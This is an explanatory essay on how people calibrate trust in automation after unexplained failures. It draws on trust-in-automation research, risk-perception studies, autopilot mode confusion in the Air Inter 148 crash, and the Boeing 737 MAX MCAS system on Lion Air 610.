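# Unexplained AI behavior and the trust of people who bear its risks without controlling it

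## Operators, passengers and third parties: who bears the risk and who has control

Automated systems sometimes do things that nobody nearby can explain. A driverless car stops in the middle of a lane, or a program sends a stranger a message that no person asked it to send. The people affected then have to decide how far to trust the system, but only some of them have any control over it. Much of the early research on trust in automation studied people at the controls, such as pilots and plant workers. Passengers and bystanders can bear the same risks with less information and fewer options.

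An invented case shows the difference. A robotaxi, a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver, brakes hard on a city street for no apparent reason. The car is still on trial, so a company employee sits behind the wheel as a safety driver. A passenger is in the back, and a cyclist is riding a few metres behind the car.

The safety driver has the best view of the road ahead, and probably a display of what the car's sensors have picked up. The company has trained this person, may have pointed out where the software is weak, and can go through the car's logs with them after the shift. The safety driver can also take over, steer around whatever it was, or switch the system off for the rest of the day. Such a person is an operator: someone who has the controls and the duty to supervise. (Researchers who study cockpits call the moment itself an automation surprise.)

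A passenger in the back seat can see little of the road and cannot steer. A screen may show a line of text about the stop, and the company may send an apology through its app, but the passenger cannot check either. The passenger chose this ride and can refuse the next one, but that does not help during the rest of this ride.

The cyclist sees brake lights and a bumper getting closer, but cannot see what is in front of the car. The company doesn't know who the cyclist is, so it won't send a message. The cyclist can only brake, leave a wider gap behind such cars in future, or complain to the company or the city. The cyclist is a third party, a person who neither chose the system nor controls it, and who can avoid the next encounter only by staying off the street.

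The vehicle may have braked correctly for a child stepping out from behind a van, whom only the roof sensors could detect, or its software may have mistaken a plastic bag for a child. The cyclist cannot tell which happened, and mostly neither can the passenger in the back seat. If the braking was a mistake, it was an unexplained error, meaning a failure whose cause the affected person can neither see nor find out at the time.

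### Trust, reliance and calibration

The usual vocabulary for such situations comes from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review in *Human Factors*. They treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will serve a person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person can be harmed. Reliance is behaviour, such as switching the automation on, leaving it on or getting into the car.

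Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance because other factors also affect whether a person relies on a system. They borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A person may also rely on a system without trusting it much, such as someone who boards a robotaxi at two in the morning because there is no bus.

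Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust, or trust that exceeds the system's capability, can lead to what Lee and See call misuse. In one of their examples, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*'s automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trust that falls short of capability. It can lead to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

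High trust is therefore not a fault in itself, and trusting people are not always less careful than others. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the others caught 18.7%.

Two finer measures of trust matter when errors are unexplained. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in capability between systems. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next. A person whose trust in a system is right on average can still do badly on both measures.

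Lee and See also divide the information that trust rests on into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). After the hard stop, all three people have one new piece of information about performance, but only the safety driver is likely to learn much about process. The car's purpose is to carry the passenger, and the cyclist has to assume that the designers also cared about whoever was behind it. According to the research on trust between people that Lee and See draw on, trust that rests on only one of these kinds of information tends to be fragile.

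The cyclist fits this framework less well than the other two. The most widely used definition in Lee and See's review describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They take this to mean that people willingly put themselves at risk by delegating something. A passenger delegates the driving, but a cyclist delegates nothing and still depends on the car not to cause a crash. For a third party, "reliance" can only mean choices such as how close to ride to the car or whether to step out in front of it.

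Third parties also need a basis for trust other than experience as users. Lee and See point to reputation, gossip and institutions. For example, people trust engineers they have never met because engineers are trained and regulated. A cyclist's trust in an unfamiliar robotaxi is probably mostly of this kind, so it would depend heavily on what companies and regulators say after something goes wrong.

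### What it is worth to know the cause

Suppose a car makes 100 trips, 20 of them in fog. It fails on ten trips, all of them in fog. One person learns that fog caused the failures by interfering with a sensor. Another knows only that the car failed on ten of its 100 trips.

The first person correctly expects the car to fail on half of all foggy trips and on none of the clear ones. The second expects it to fail on 10% of trips in any weather. That estimate is 40 percentage points too low in fog, where the second person trusts the car too much, and 10 points too high in clear weather, where they trust it too little. Yet over all hundred trips, the second person expects ten failures and ten occur. In a survey about how often the car fails overall, both people would therefore appear equally well calibrated.

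Scoring each trip separately shows the difference. A common method is to square the gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for a failure, 0 for none), then average the results over all trips. This average penalty is 0.05 for the informed person and 0.09 for the uninformed person. In Lee and See's terms, the uninformed person lacks resolution and temporal specificity.

Eighty trips in clear weather without a failure do not prove that the failure rate in those conditions is zero, because a true rate of 3.7% would still produce such a run about one time in twenty. A person who understands why the sensor fails in fog has a better reason to relax on a clear day than one who has only counted trips, and can also guess that steam or heavy spray might cause the same trouble.

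An uninformed person who watched all hundred trips would probably work out the pattern alone. But a passenger who took ten of them would, on average, experience two foggy trips and one failure, which is very little evidence, and a cyclist would have even less.

Some evidence suggests that this sort of experience teaches people little. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge the output of an AI system that classifies skin lesions. (XAI is short for explainable AI, systems that explain their output in some way.) Each participant saw 15 cases. Beforehand, some saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, and one group also learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could change the result a great deal. Of these introductions, only the disclosure of limitations reliably affected how closely people's case-by-case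 judgments matched the system's performance. That match did not improve progressively over the 15 cases.

Only the researchers had the true diagnoses, so participants had little to learn from, and the study is a weak test of learning from feedback. Their position was similar to that of a passenger who feels a car brake and never finds out whether it had to.

The value of knowing about the fog is easy to calculate for someone who can act. Let *L* be a person's loss from a failure, and let *c* be their loss from avoiding the risk on one trip, for instance by taking the wheel or catching a bus. Assume that avoidance always works. An uninformed person cannot tell the trips apart, so they can either accept the risk on all hundred, at an expected loss of 10*L*, or avoid it on all hundred, at a loss of 100*c*. An informed person can also avoid the risk on only the 20 foggy trips, at a loss of 20*c*.

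What the knowledge saves depends on how *c* compares with *L*:

- If *c* is less than a tenth of *L*, both people avoid the risk, but the informed person skips 80 needless precautions and saves 80*c*.
- If *c* is between a tenth and a half of *L*, the uninformed person carries on regardless and the informed person does not. The saving is 10*L* − 20*c*. With a failure that costs 10 and a precaution that costs 2, that is 60 out of an expected loss of 100.
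- If *c* is more than half of *L*, even the informed person carries on in fog, and the knowledge saves nothing.

A person who cannot act is in the last of these situations, because *c* is in effect infinite for them. A passenger already on the motorway when the fog comes down faces even odds of a failure with or without the explanation. So does a cyclist who meets the car on the only road home, if the failure endangers people behind the car. By this measure, the explanation is worth nothing to either of them, although it is worth a good deal to the safety driver.

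The accounting leaves some things out. Few people are entirely without options for long. The passenger can check the forecast before booking again, and the cyclist can hang back on foggy mornings. The knowledge can also help a company or regulator, who can do more with a report that the cars fail in fog than with a complaint that a car braked for no reason, but this depends on whether the person who has control listens. Finally, the informed passenger can stop worrying on 80 trips out of 100 but may worry much more on the other 20, with nothing to do about it, so some people may prefer not to know.

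### Imposed, dreaded and unknown risks

People may also judge a risk of a given size differently when they have no choice about taking it. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure this difference. He assumed that national accident records show which trade-offs between danger and benefit a society has come to accept, and that those preferences last long enough to be useful for prediction. He estimated the risk of death and the benefit for a number of activities and plotted one against the other, with separate curves for voluntary and involuntary activities. From the gap between the curves, he concluded that the public will accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also suggested that the acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit.

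Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis on Starr's own data and found little of his arithmetic sound. The involuntary curve rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. In the best fit to the other three points, involuntary risk rose with roughly the sixth power of benefit, while voluntary risk rose with the power 1.8.

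If so, the ratio between accepted voluntary and involuntary risk is not fixed. Doubling the benefit would multiply the accepted voluntary risk by about 3.5 and the accepted involuntary risk by 64. This would shrink the gap eighteenfold, and the fitted lines would eventually cross. The data points were also uncertain. Starr had estimated the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave about $100.

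They called any numerical ratio drawn from these data speculative. They also noted that Starr had included proper caveats, which later users tended to drop, and they agreed that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure appear to affect whether people accept a risk. The direction of Starr's finding is therefore plausible, but the figure of 1,000 can't be used to decide how much safer a robotaxi should be for cyclists than for riders.

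Starr's method has a further weakness when applied to third parties. Accident records show what people put up with, given what they knew and what they could do about it. Someone who keeps cycling to work among robotaxis would be counted as accepting the risk.

Another approach is to ask people how they see different risks. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues had members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands rate 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, on nine scales, including how voluntary, controllable, new and dreaded each risk was. Ratings on many of the scales were correlated, so the researchers could summarise them with two factors. One, which later work called "dread", covered risks that are catastrophic, likely to kill and frightening at a gut level. The other, "unknown", covered risks that are new,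 delayed in their effects, and poorly understood by science or by the people who face them.

In the 1978 data, involuntary risks were grouped with unknown ones. By Slovic's 1987 account, dread had come to include a lack of control and an unfair split of risks and benefits. A cyclist behind an erratic robotaxi faces a new and poorly understood risk, has no control over the car and gets no benefit from the ride, although a single car is unlikely to kill many people at once.

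Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 US residents. Participants ranked the 30 hazards by risk in nearly the same order as in 1978 (the two rankings correlate at 0.83), but voluntariness had become more closely tied to dread. Its loading, a measure of how closely a scale goes with a factor, rose from 0.03 to 0.65 on the dread factor and fell from 0.89 to 0.64 on the unknown factor. Controllability had shifted to dread even more clearly.

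This makes it hard to tell what people object to about an imposed risk. Participants largely rated the same risks as involuntary and uncontrollable, with a correlation of 0.80. After Fox-Glassman and Weber adjusted for the other eight scales, each step towards "involuntary" on the seven-point scale was also associated with 15.6 more points of perceived benefit. Average benefit scores ranged from 13 for smoking to 86 for electric power. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that societies are more willing to impose a risk when the benefit is high. A gap like the one Starr found could therefore reflect dread, lack of control or differences in benefit, as well as the absence of choice.

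Flying is the item on the list closest to a passenger's position, and comparing it with driving helps separate control from voluntariness. Participants rated the two as about equally voluntary (2.88 for commercial aviation and 3.04 for motor vehicles, where 1 is fully voluntary). They rated flying as much less controllable (2.68 against 4.41, where 7 is fully controllable) and dreaded it more (4.49 against 2.56). Lack of control may partly explain the greater dread, but so may the number of people killed in a single air crash.

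The dread did not make them stricter, however. When asked how much the risk would have to change to be acceptable, the participants who had rated risks wanted motor vehicles to be nearly eight times safer and thought commercial aviation could be somewhat riskier than it is. If people simply demanded more safety where they had less control, we would expect the opposite. But the measure looks noisy, since the group had only 33 people and they also wanted skiing to be twelve times safer.

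In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, participants saw hazards that scored high on the unknown factor as less risky, although one might expect people to fear what they don't understand. Participants also accepted a lower level of risk from these hazards, but this is weak evidence that people hold poorly understood technologies to a tougher standard. The researchers calculated the acceptable level by dividing perceived risk by the change that people wanted, so a hazard that seems less risky tends to get a lower acceptable level automatically. Newness alone was associated with higher perceived risk when the other scales were held constant.

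All these ratings concern the risks that whole technologies pose to society. The instructions for motor vehicles, for example, asked participants to consider drivers, passengers, bicyclists and pedestrians together, so a single rating covers both the driver and the pedestrian. Surveys that compare riders with non-riders come closer to separating these groups.

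## Airline pilots and autopilot modes

Airline pilots are better placed than most people to cope when automation does something odd. They have the controls, a full set of instruments, years of training and a second pilot to ask. Even so, they sometimes don't know what their autopilot is doing, often because they have lost track of its mode.

A mode is a setting that determines what a machine does with an input. In one mode an autopilot holds whatever compass heading the pilot dials in, and in another it follows a route stored in the flight computer. Other modes control climbs and descents. Pilots of the Boeing 737-300 had at least five ways of changing altitude (Sarter and Woods, 1993, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*). Small lettering on a display in front of each pilot shows which modes are active.

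An autopilot can also change mode without a command. In the most ordinary case, the aircraft nears the altitude the pilot has selected, and the autopilot switches from climbing to holding that altitude. Pilots generally expect this because they chose the altitude.

Other mode changes protect the aircraft. Suppose a pilot selects vertical-speed mode and sets a climb rate too high for the engines to sustain, so the aircraft slows down. Before the speed becomes unsafe, the autopilot drops the requested rate and switches to a mode that protects airspeed. The climb rate then changes sharply without any action by the pilots.

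A mode can also change as a side effect of an input meant for something else. Sarter and Woods explain the 1990 crash of an airliner at Bangalore this way. When a pilot selected a lower altitude, the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target, so the selection also activated "open descent", a mode in which the engines go to idle and the aircraft pitches down to keep up its speed. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to avoid the crash with the engines at idle.

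Mode confusion occurs when an operator is wrong about which mode a machine is in, so an input has an effect the operator did not intend. An automation surprise is the moment the operator notices that something unexpected has happened. A crew can be confused for some time before noticing, and sometimes never notices.

### Air Inter 148 and the number 33

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg from Lyon in darkness and cloud. It flew into a mountain 19.5 km short of the runway, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. A commission of investigation reconstructed the flight in the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

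The crew had prepared for a different approach and changed their plan late. A controller guided them by radar, but their last turn was too tight to line them up with the runway, and they were busy correcting this when it was time to descend. The procedure required a steady descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees, which the captain had worked out aloud in his briefing.

The A320's autopilot had two pairs of modes: heading and vertical speed, and track over the ground and flight-path angle. A button in the middle of the control panel switched between the pairs. Further to the right, a single knob and window served for both vertical speed and angle. In angle mode, dialling in 3.3 gave a descent of 3.3 degrees, which is about 800 feet per minute at normal approach speed. In vertical-speed mode, the window showed hundreds of feet per minute as two digits, so 33 meant 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft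 descended at that rate, about four times the proper one.

Several features of the panel made a mix-up more likely. The digits in the window were three times as large as the letters showing the mode. A button identical to the mode button was beside the knob and only changed the altitude display to metres. The A320 was also the first aircraft with a flight-path-angle mode, so neither pilot could have used one on an earlier type. The captain had flown 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61.

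No recorder had stored the active mode, and neither pilot mentioned it, so the investigators simulated the descent in both modes and compared the results with the recorded flight. In angle mode, even the steepest setting, 9.9 degrees, produced a descent rate of only about 3,050 feet per minute. Vertical-speed mode matched the recorded flight much better, and the commission concluded that it had almost certainly been active throughout the last turn and the descent.

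Why the crew descended in that mode at that rate is less certain. The commission kept three explanations:

- The pilots believed that the autopilot was in angle mode, because they had forgotten to switch or had pressed the wrong button. The commission considered this "quite probable".
- The captain knew that he was in vertical-speed mode but dialled in 33 mechanically, because that was the number from the briefing. The commission considered this "quite probable" too.
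- The equipment malfunctioned, either because the mode button failed or because the autopilot received a different value from the one on display. The commission considered this very improbable.

Only the first of these explanations is mode confusion in the strict sense. The crash is often cited as the textbook case, but the investigators did not choose between the first two explanations. The US Federal Aviation Administration's summary of the crash, *Airbus A320-111*, likewise lists inadvertent selection of vertical-speed mode as a possible cause that nobody conclusively established.

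The commission's figures roughly explain why it ranked a malfunction last. Incident reports suggested that A320 crews made this kind of mode error, and did not notice it for some time, about once in 100,000 flying hours. Investigators knew of one control panel that had passed on a wrong value, in three incidents eight months after the crash, and they estimated the rate of such faults at about one per million hours. On these rates alone, a crew error would be about ten times as likely. But the commission thought a malfunction would have been the hardest of the three possible causes to detect, because the pilots would have seen the correct setting on the panel. This makes a malfunction somewhat more likely in a case where nobody noticed anything. The commission also warned that incident reports tend to understate how common such events are.

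Whatever started the descent, the crew had 58 seconds to notice it. About 40 seconds before impact, the vertical-speed indicator reached the end of its scale and turned amber. With 28 seconds left, the captain noticed that the aircraft was going too fast and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why the speed had risen. With 16 seconds left, he said they would have to make sure it didn't descend, though the commission could not be sure he meant the aircraft. The co-pilot then reported on their alignment with the runway, and the conversation stayed on that.

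The commission blamed several things for this, according to the FAA's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (2022). The pilots spoke little and did not cross-check each other's settings. A sudden increase in workload drew both pilots' attention to the sideways error. The instruments were adequate for normal flight but did too little to alert a crew who had made a wrong entry. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, which French rules did not then require.

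The passengers had even less to go on. None of the survivors remembered any sign of a problem before the impact.

### What pilots could predict and explain

Earl Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots in the late 1980s. He thought the questions pilots asked most often in automated cockpits were "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" About 55% of the surveyed pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them.

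Sarter and Woods sent questionnaires to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. Of those who replied, 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that the plane's flight computer had modes and features they did not understand. Because only 15% replied, pilots who had a memorable experience to report may be over-represented.

Experience seemed to help. 79% of pilots with less than 1,200 hours on the aircraft still encountered surprises, compared with 33% of those with more. But this compares different pilots at one point in time, so it does not show how any one pilot learned.

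Sarter and Woods also asked pilots for examples, and received 28 reports of mode changes that the pilots had not commanded and 38 about the logic of the mode that calculates a vertical path for the whole flight. In one case, air traffic control had told a crew to cruise at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, and the crew had not updated the computer. The aircraft did not start down at the point where the descent should have begun. By the time the crew worked out why, their speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. The computer then put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

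Questionnaires capture only what pilots notice and remember, so Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen were experienced on the 737-300 and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers built the flight around the problems they had already collected and asked the pilots questions during its quiet periods.

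Routine work went well. Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with tasks such as changing the route or setting up a landing approach. The unusual situations were much harder:

- Before take-off, the researchers asked how each pilot would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step. Of the four who included it, one thought it was simply standard procedure and didn't know what it was for.
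- Only five pilots expected both of the main mode indications that appear during take-off.
- Eleven could not say what happens if a pilot asks for too steep a climb in vertical-speed mode, which is the protective change of mode described above. All six trainees were among them.
- Asked to leave the automatic approach mode late in the descent, as they might have to do to avoid another aircraft, seven pilots knew no way of doing it. Three could name all three ways.

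The researchers also cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The only sign of the failure on the display was the disappearance of some symbols.

These shares are not error rates for ordinary flights, because Sarter and Woods chose situations in which they expected trouble, the sample was small, and several answers were verbal. In a real abandoned take-off, some pilots might have held the levers back by hand, as a few argued afterwards. The study does show that pilots could operate the system routinely without being able to predict it.

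Many didn't realise this themselves. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards. Sarter and Woods concluded that pilots were probably overconfident about how well they understood the automation, since the simulator revealed more and worse problems than the surveys had suggested. This overconfidence concerns the pilots' own knowledge, whereas Lee and See's calibration concerns the machine's capability. The two are related, because a pilot who doesn't know that a mode can change by itself has no reason to watch for the change.

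### How often surprises happen now, and what follows

A later survey, reported in *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017), gives some idea of how common surprises became in everyday flying. In it, 200 airline pilots answered a questionnaire about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 described such an event. The researchers recruited the pilots largely through the Dutch pilots' association, pilots' websites and pre-flight briefings.

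Pilots were estimated to have about three surprises each per year. In 90% of cases the aircraft did not end up in an undesired state, and only one case led to damage. Each pilot was estimated to have a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years.

Of the 180 pilots, 106 (59%) said that the event had not changed their trust. On a six-point scale from no change to much less trust, only 17 (9%) chose one of the three points at the less-trust end.

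De Boer and Dekker used these answers to compare two theories. In the first, by Parasuraman and Manzey, a surprise begins with a lapse in an individual operator's attention. After the automation has worked well for a long time, the operator trusts it too much, stops checking it and misses a failure. The theory predicts that even one bad experience may reduce trust considerably. In the second, by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, pilots constantly try to make sense of a complicated situation, using whatever understanding they have of the system. A surprise occurs when events no longer fit that understanding. The pilot then has to revise it, but does not necessarily lose trust in the automation.

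De Boer and Dekker identified three points on which the theories' predictions differ, and the data favoured the second theory on all three. First, pilots' trust mostly stayed the same. Second, pilots discovered the problem themselves in 89% of cases, while alerts accounted for 7% and colleagues for 5%. De Boer and Dekker argue that if complacency were the cause, something outside the pilot would usually have to draw attention to the problem. Third, pilots seldom blamed too much trust or a poor grasp of the situation.

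The third result is weaker than it looks because much of the support for the sense-making theory depends on how the researchers interpreted one answer. Pilots most often blamed a system malfunction, which they did for 63% of the events. De Boer and Dekker reinterpret this as a lack of understanding because aircraft systems rarely fail. That may well be right, but it is not the explanation the pilots gave. Pilots blamed excessive trust or complacency 38 times, or for 21% of the 180 events. The paper's figure of 12% is a share of all 315 reasons that pilots named, whereas the 63% for malfunctions is a share of events.

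A survey of surprises also leaves out the cases that would best fit the first theory, because a pilot who never notices an error has no surprise to report. Even if the crew of Air Inter 148 had survived by luck, they would not have appeared in such a survey unless someone had told them afterwards how fast they had been descending. This makes the 89% hard to interpret, since a complacent pilot may miss the problem altogether.

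The finding on trust may also have a simpler explanation. The median pilot in the sample flew 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is roughly one in every hundred flights. A pilot who has been surprised that often for ten years has little reason to change their view of the system after one more surprise. Unchanged trust could therefore mean that the pilot's trust already matched the system's reliability, or that the pilot ignored the warning. De Boer and Dekker had no measure of how reliable each system was and asked about trust only in retrospect, so their data cannot show which.

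There is a reasonable case against treating autopilot surprises mainly as a pilot's personal failing. According to a 2013 report on flight-path systems published by the FAA, training had been unable to eliminate these errors completely because the systems are complex. Sarter and Woods reached a similar view twenty years earlier and recommended clearer displays as well as better training.

### What a surprise does to a pilot's trust

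A surprise is most useful when the pilot finds out what caused it. The crew whose aircraft failed to descend learned that the computer depends on an up-to-date cruise altitude. They could trust the system as much as before, as long as they checked that entry after a change of plan. Laboratory tests examine a similar idea by telling people in advance why an automated aid goes wrong.

The simulator study offers weak evidence that experience can produce this sort of selective reliance. For a task at low altitude, where looking down at a keyboard is risky, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots chose the simple control panel over the flight computer. For an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, where they had more time, 11 of the 14 chose the computer. Most of the trainees made the opposite choice in each situation. There were only six trainees, but the experienced pilots do seem to have matched their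 reliance to the conditions.

At other times, pilots give up on a mode because they can't make it do what they want. In one report to Sarter and Woods, a crew had to turn left and hold their altitude during the final descent. They tried two other modes, but neither would engage, so they turned off all the automatic flight systems. Other pilots wrote that they had lost confidence in the flight director, a display that shows where to steer, because it gave abrupt or needless commands.

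In a crowded approach, turning the system off may be the safest choice. But it adds work at a busy moment, and the pilot may never find out why the mode would not disengage. Sarter and Woods noticed that pilots can avoid the parts of the system they understand poorly by using only a few familiar methods. Their gaps in knowledge then stay hidden until an unusual situation exposes them. Neither study followed pilots over time, so it is unclear how often a surprise leads them to stop using the automation long term.

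Pilots sometimes cannot find out why an aircraft behaved as it did. They may not know that the system responsible exists, as happened on the Boeing 737 MAX, or an investigation may fail to find the cause. The captain of Air Inter 148 had an unexplained incident in another A320 on 4 December 1991, about seven weeks before his death. He was levelling off at the end of a descent when the aircraft's rate of descent rose to 5,000 feet per minute. He overrode the autopilot and levelled the aircraft himself. The airline and the manufacturer investigated but could not explain the incident, though they suggested either a sudden change in the wind or the captain's use of the airbrakes.

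He couldn't tell which of these possibilities was true, and the lesson for him was different in each case. If the wind was responsible, he had little reason to change his view of the autopilot or of himself. If he had misused the airbrakes, he needed to change his technique. If the autopilot had a fault that the investigators missed, he should have watched its descents more closely.

On the day of the crash, during the earlier flight from Paris to Lyon, the captain discussed the incident with another captain on the flight deck. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's investigators thought the incident had probably reinforced his doubts about his own abilities on the A320. He had put off moving to the aircraft for as long as he could, and at Strasbourg he preferred the type of approach and the display he knew best.

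This general caution did not extend to the autopilot's basic modes, which resembled those on his previous aircraft. From how he handled the rising speed, the investigators inferred that he was almost totally confident that the autopilot would do what he had asked, or what he thought he had asked. His earlier scare had also involved an A320 that descended much too fast, yet nothing on the recordings suggests that he checked the rate of descent this time. Because he had died, the investigators had to infer his state of mind from recordings and colleagues' statements. The workload of those last 58 seconds may be enough to explain why he didn't check it.

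## The Boeing 737 MAX: pilots who were not told about a control system

The crew of Air Inter 148 had learned about both of the modes they may have confused, but when the Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017, its pilots did not know about a new system that could push the nose down by itself. Boeing had left the system out of their manuals and training. Two of the aircraft crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

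### What MCAS did

The control system was software in the flight control computers called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots needed no simulator training to switch to it, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official account of the Lion Air crash by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators.

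MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust its angle, or "trim" the aircraft, so they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack was too high, MCAS trimmed the nose down. The pilot could stop or reverse this with a thumb switch. But if the angle of attack still seemed too high five seconds after the pilot let go of the switch, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

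MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, so a single faulty sensor could activate it in normal flight. During development, Boeing had raised the maximum stabilizer movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the nose-down limit. Boeing did not update a key safety document after raising it, and KNKT thought some of the FAA's own specialists might not have known about the change.

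Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual in 2016, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that the system worked in the background, that pilots would not normally encounter it, and that an existing procedure would deal with any malfunction.

Pilots were unlikely to learn about such a failure from experience, so they had to learn about it from the manufacturer. Boeing counted 25 false or genuine stall warnings around take-off, mostly from sensor failures, in more than 240 million flight hours on all 737s. At that rate, a pilot who flies 20,000 hours in a career has about a one in 500 chance of getting one.

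### Eleven minutes on Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. The next morning the aircraft left Jakarta with 189 people on board. KNKT reconstructed the flight from its recorders (times are local):

- 6:20. The two sensors disagreed by 21 degrees during the take-off run, but nothing in the cockpit showed this. Boeing had meant every MAX to have an alert for it, but a software error limited the alert to aircraft with an optional gauge, which Lion Air had not chosen. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, which is the warning of an imminent stall. It shook for most of the flight. A message then told the crew that their airspeed indicators disagreed.
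- 6:21. The altimeters disagreed too, with 340 feet on the captain's side and 570 on the first officer's. The first officer asked a controller for their altitude, but the radar was only repeating what the aircraft transmitted. The crew could see that some of their instruments were wrong. They could not see that one sensor was behind all these warnings.
- 6:22. The crew raised the flaps, as they would after any take-off. They could not have known that this armed MCAS, which trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain pulled back, trimmed up and asked for the flaps again. The aircraft lost about 600 feet.
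- 6:23 to 6:24. MCAS could not operate while the flaps were out, so the crew had found a way to stop it without knowing that it existed. The first officer looked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed and couldn't find it.
- 6:25. The flaps came up again. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of this. MCAS resumed just as the first officer found the checklist and began to read it.
- 6:25 to 6:30. MCAS trimmed the nose down 21 times, and the captain trimmed it back up each time. He said nothing about this to the first officer, who was busy with the checklist and the radio. At 6:28 the captain sent for an engineer who was travelling as a passenger. Flight attendants told each other over the interphone that there was a technical problem in the cockpit.
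- 6:30 to 6:31. The captain handed over the controls. MCAS trimmed down for eight seconds and the first officer trimmed up for one. His later corrections were also too short, and he was soon pulling on the column with a force of about 100 pounds. He said that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was arranging an altitude with the controller, answered that it was okay. The recording ended a minute after the handover.

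### How far the pilots resembled passengers

A passenger cannot inspect an aircraft and depends on other people's judgment that it is safe. The Lion Air pilots were in the same position with MCAS. They had never heard of it, so they could not ask for training on it, look for its symptoms or refuse to fly with it.

The comparison is weaker for the flight itself, because the captain kept the aircraft flying for more than five minutes after MCAS resumed, which no passenger could have done. But he could not tell which of his actions mattered. Extending the flaps had stopped the problem and retracting them brought it back, but he had no reason to connect the flaps with the problem. The flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed extended, according to Barshi, Degani and colleagues in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*.

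Barshi and colleagues also show why the aircraft's behaviour would have seemed unpredictable. On a 737, pulling back on the column normally cuts off any electric trim that is pushing the nose down. Boeing had to disable this cutoff while MCAS was active, because pilots would usually be pulling back when MCAS was needed. Whether pulling back stopped the trim therefore depended on which program was moving the stabilizer, and the pilots could not see which one it was. Barshi and colleagues class this as a mode error, although this crew had never been told that one of the modes existed.

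### The procedure the pilots already had

Boeing replied that pilots did not need to know about MCAS to stop it. They had a procedure for a runaway stabilizer, one that keeps moving without a command. The pilot holds the column firmly, disconnects the autopilot, flips two switches that cut power to the electric trim, and then trims by turning a wheel by hand. This stops the stabilizer whatever is moving it. Some American pilots also argued that the Lion Air crew should have followed the procedure.

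The best evidence for this view is the aircraft's previous flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta. It had the same faulty sensor and warnings, and its crew knew nothing about MCAS either. After 12 activations the captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself and flipped the switches. When he turned the trim back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again and flew on to Jakarta. Roger Cox, a retired investigator with the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), told Fortune (2018) that he wanted to know why one crew had coped and the next had not.

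KNKT's findings suggest several answers. The first captain had talked to the engineer about the new sensor, but the second crew didn't discuss the aircraft's earlier problems on the cockpit recording. The first crew's report after landing had also left out the two most useful facts, the shaking column and the switches. The second crew also made mistakes. The first officer couldn't find the checklist, though it was listed on the handbook's cover, and his training records showed repeated difficulty handling the aircraft. The captain never told him how much trimming the aircraft needed.

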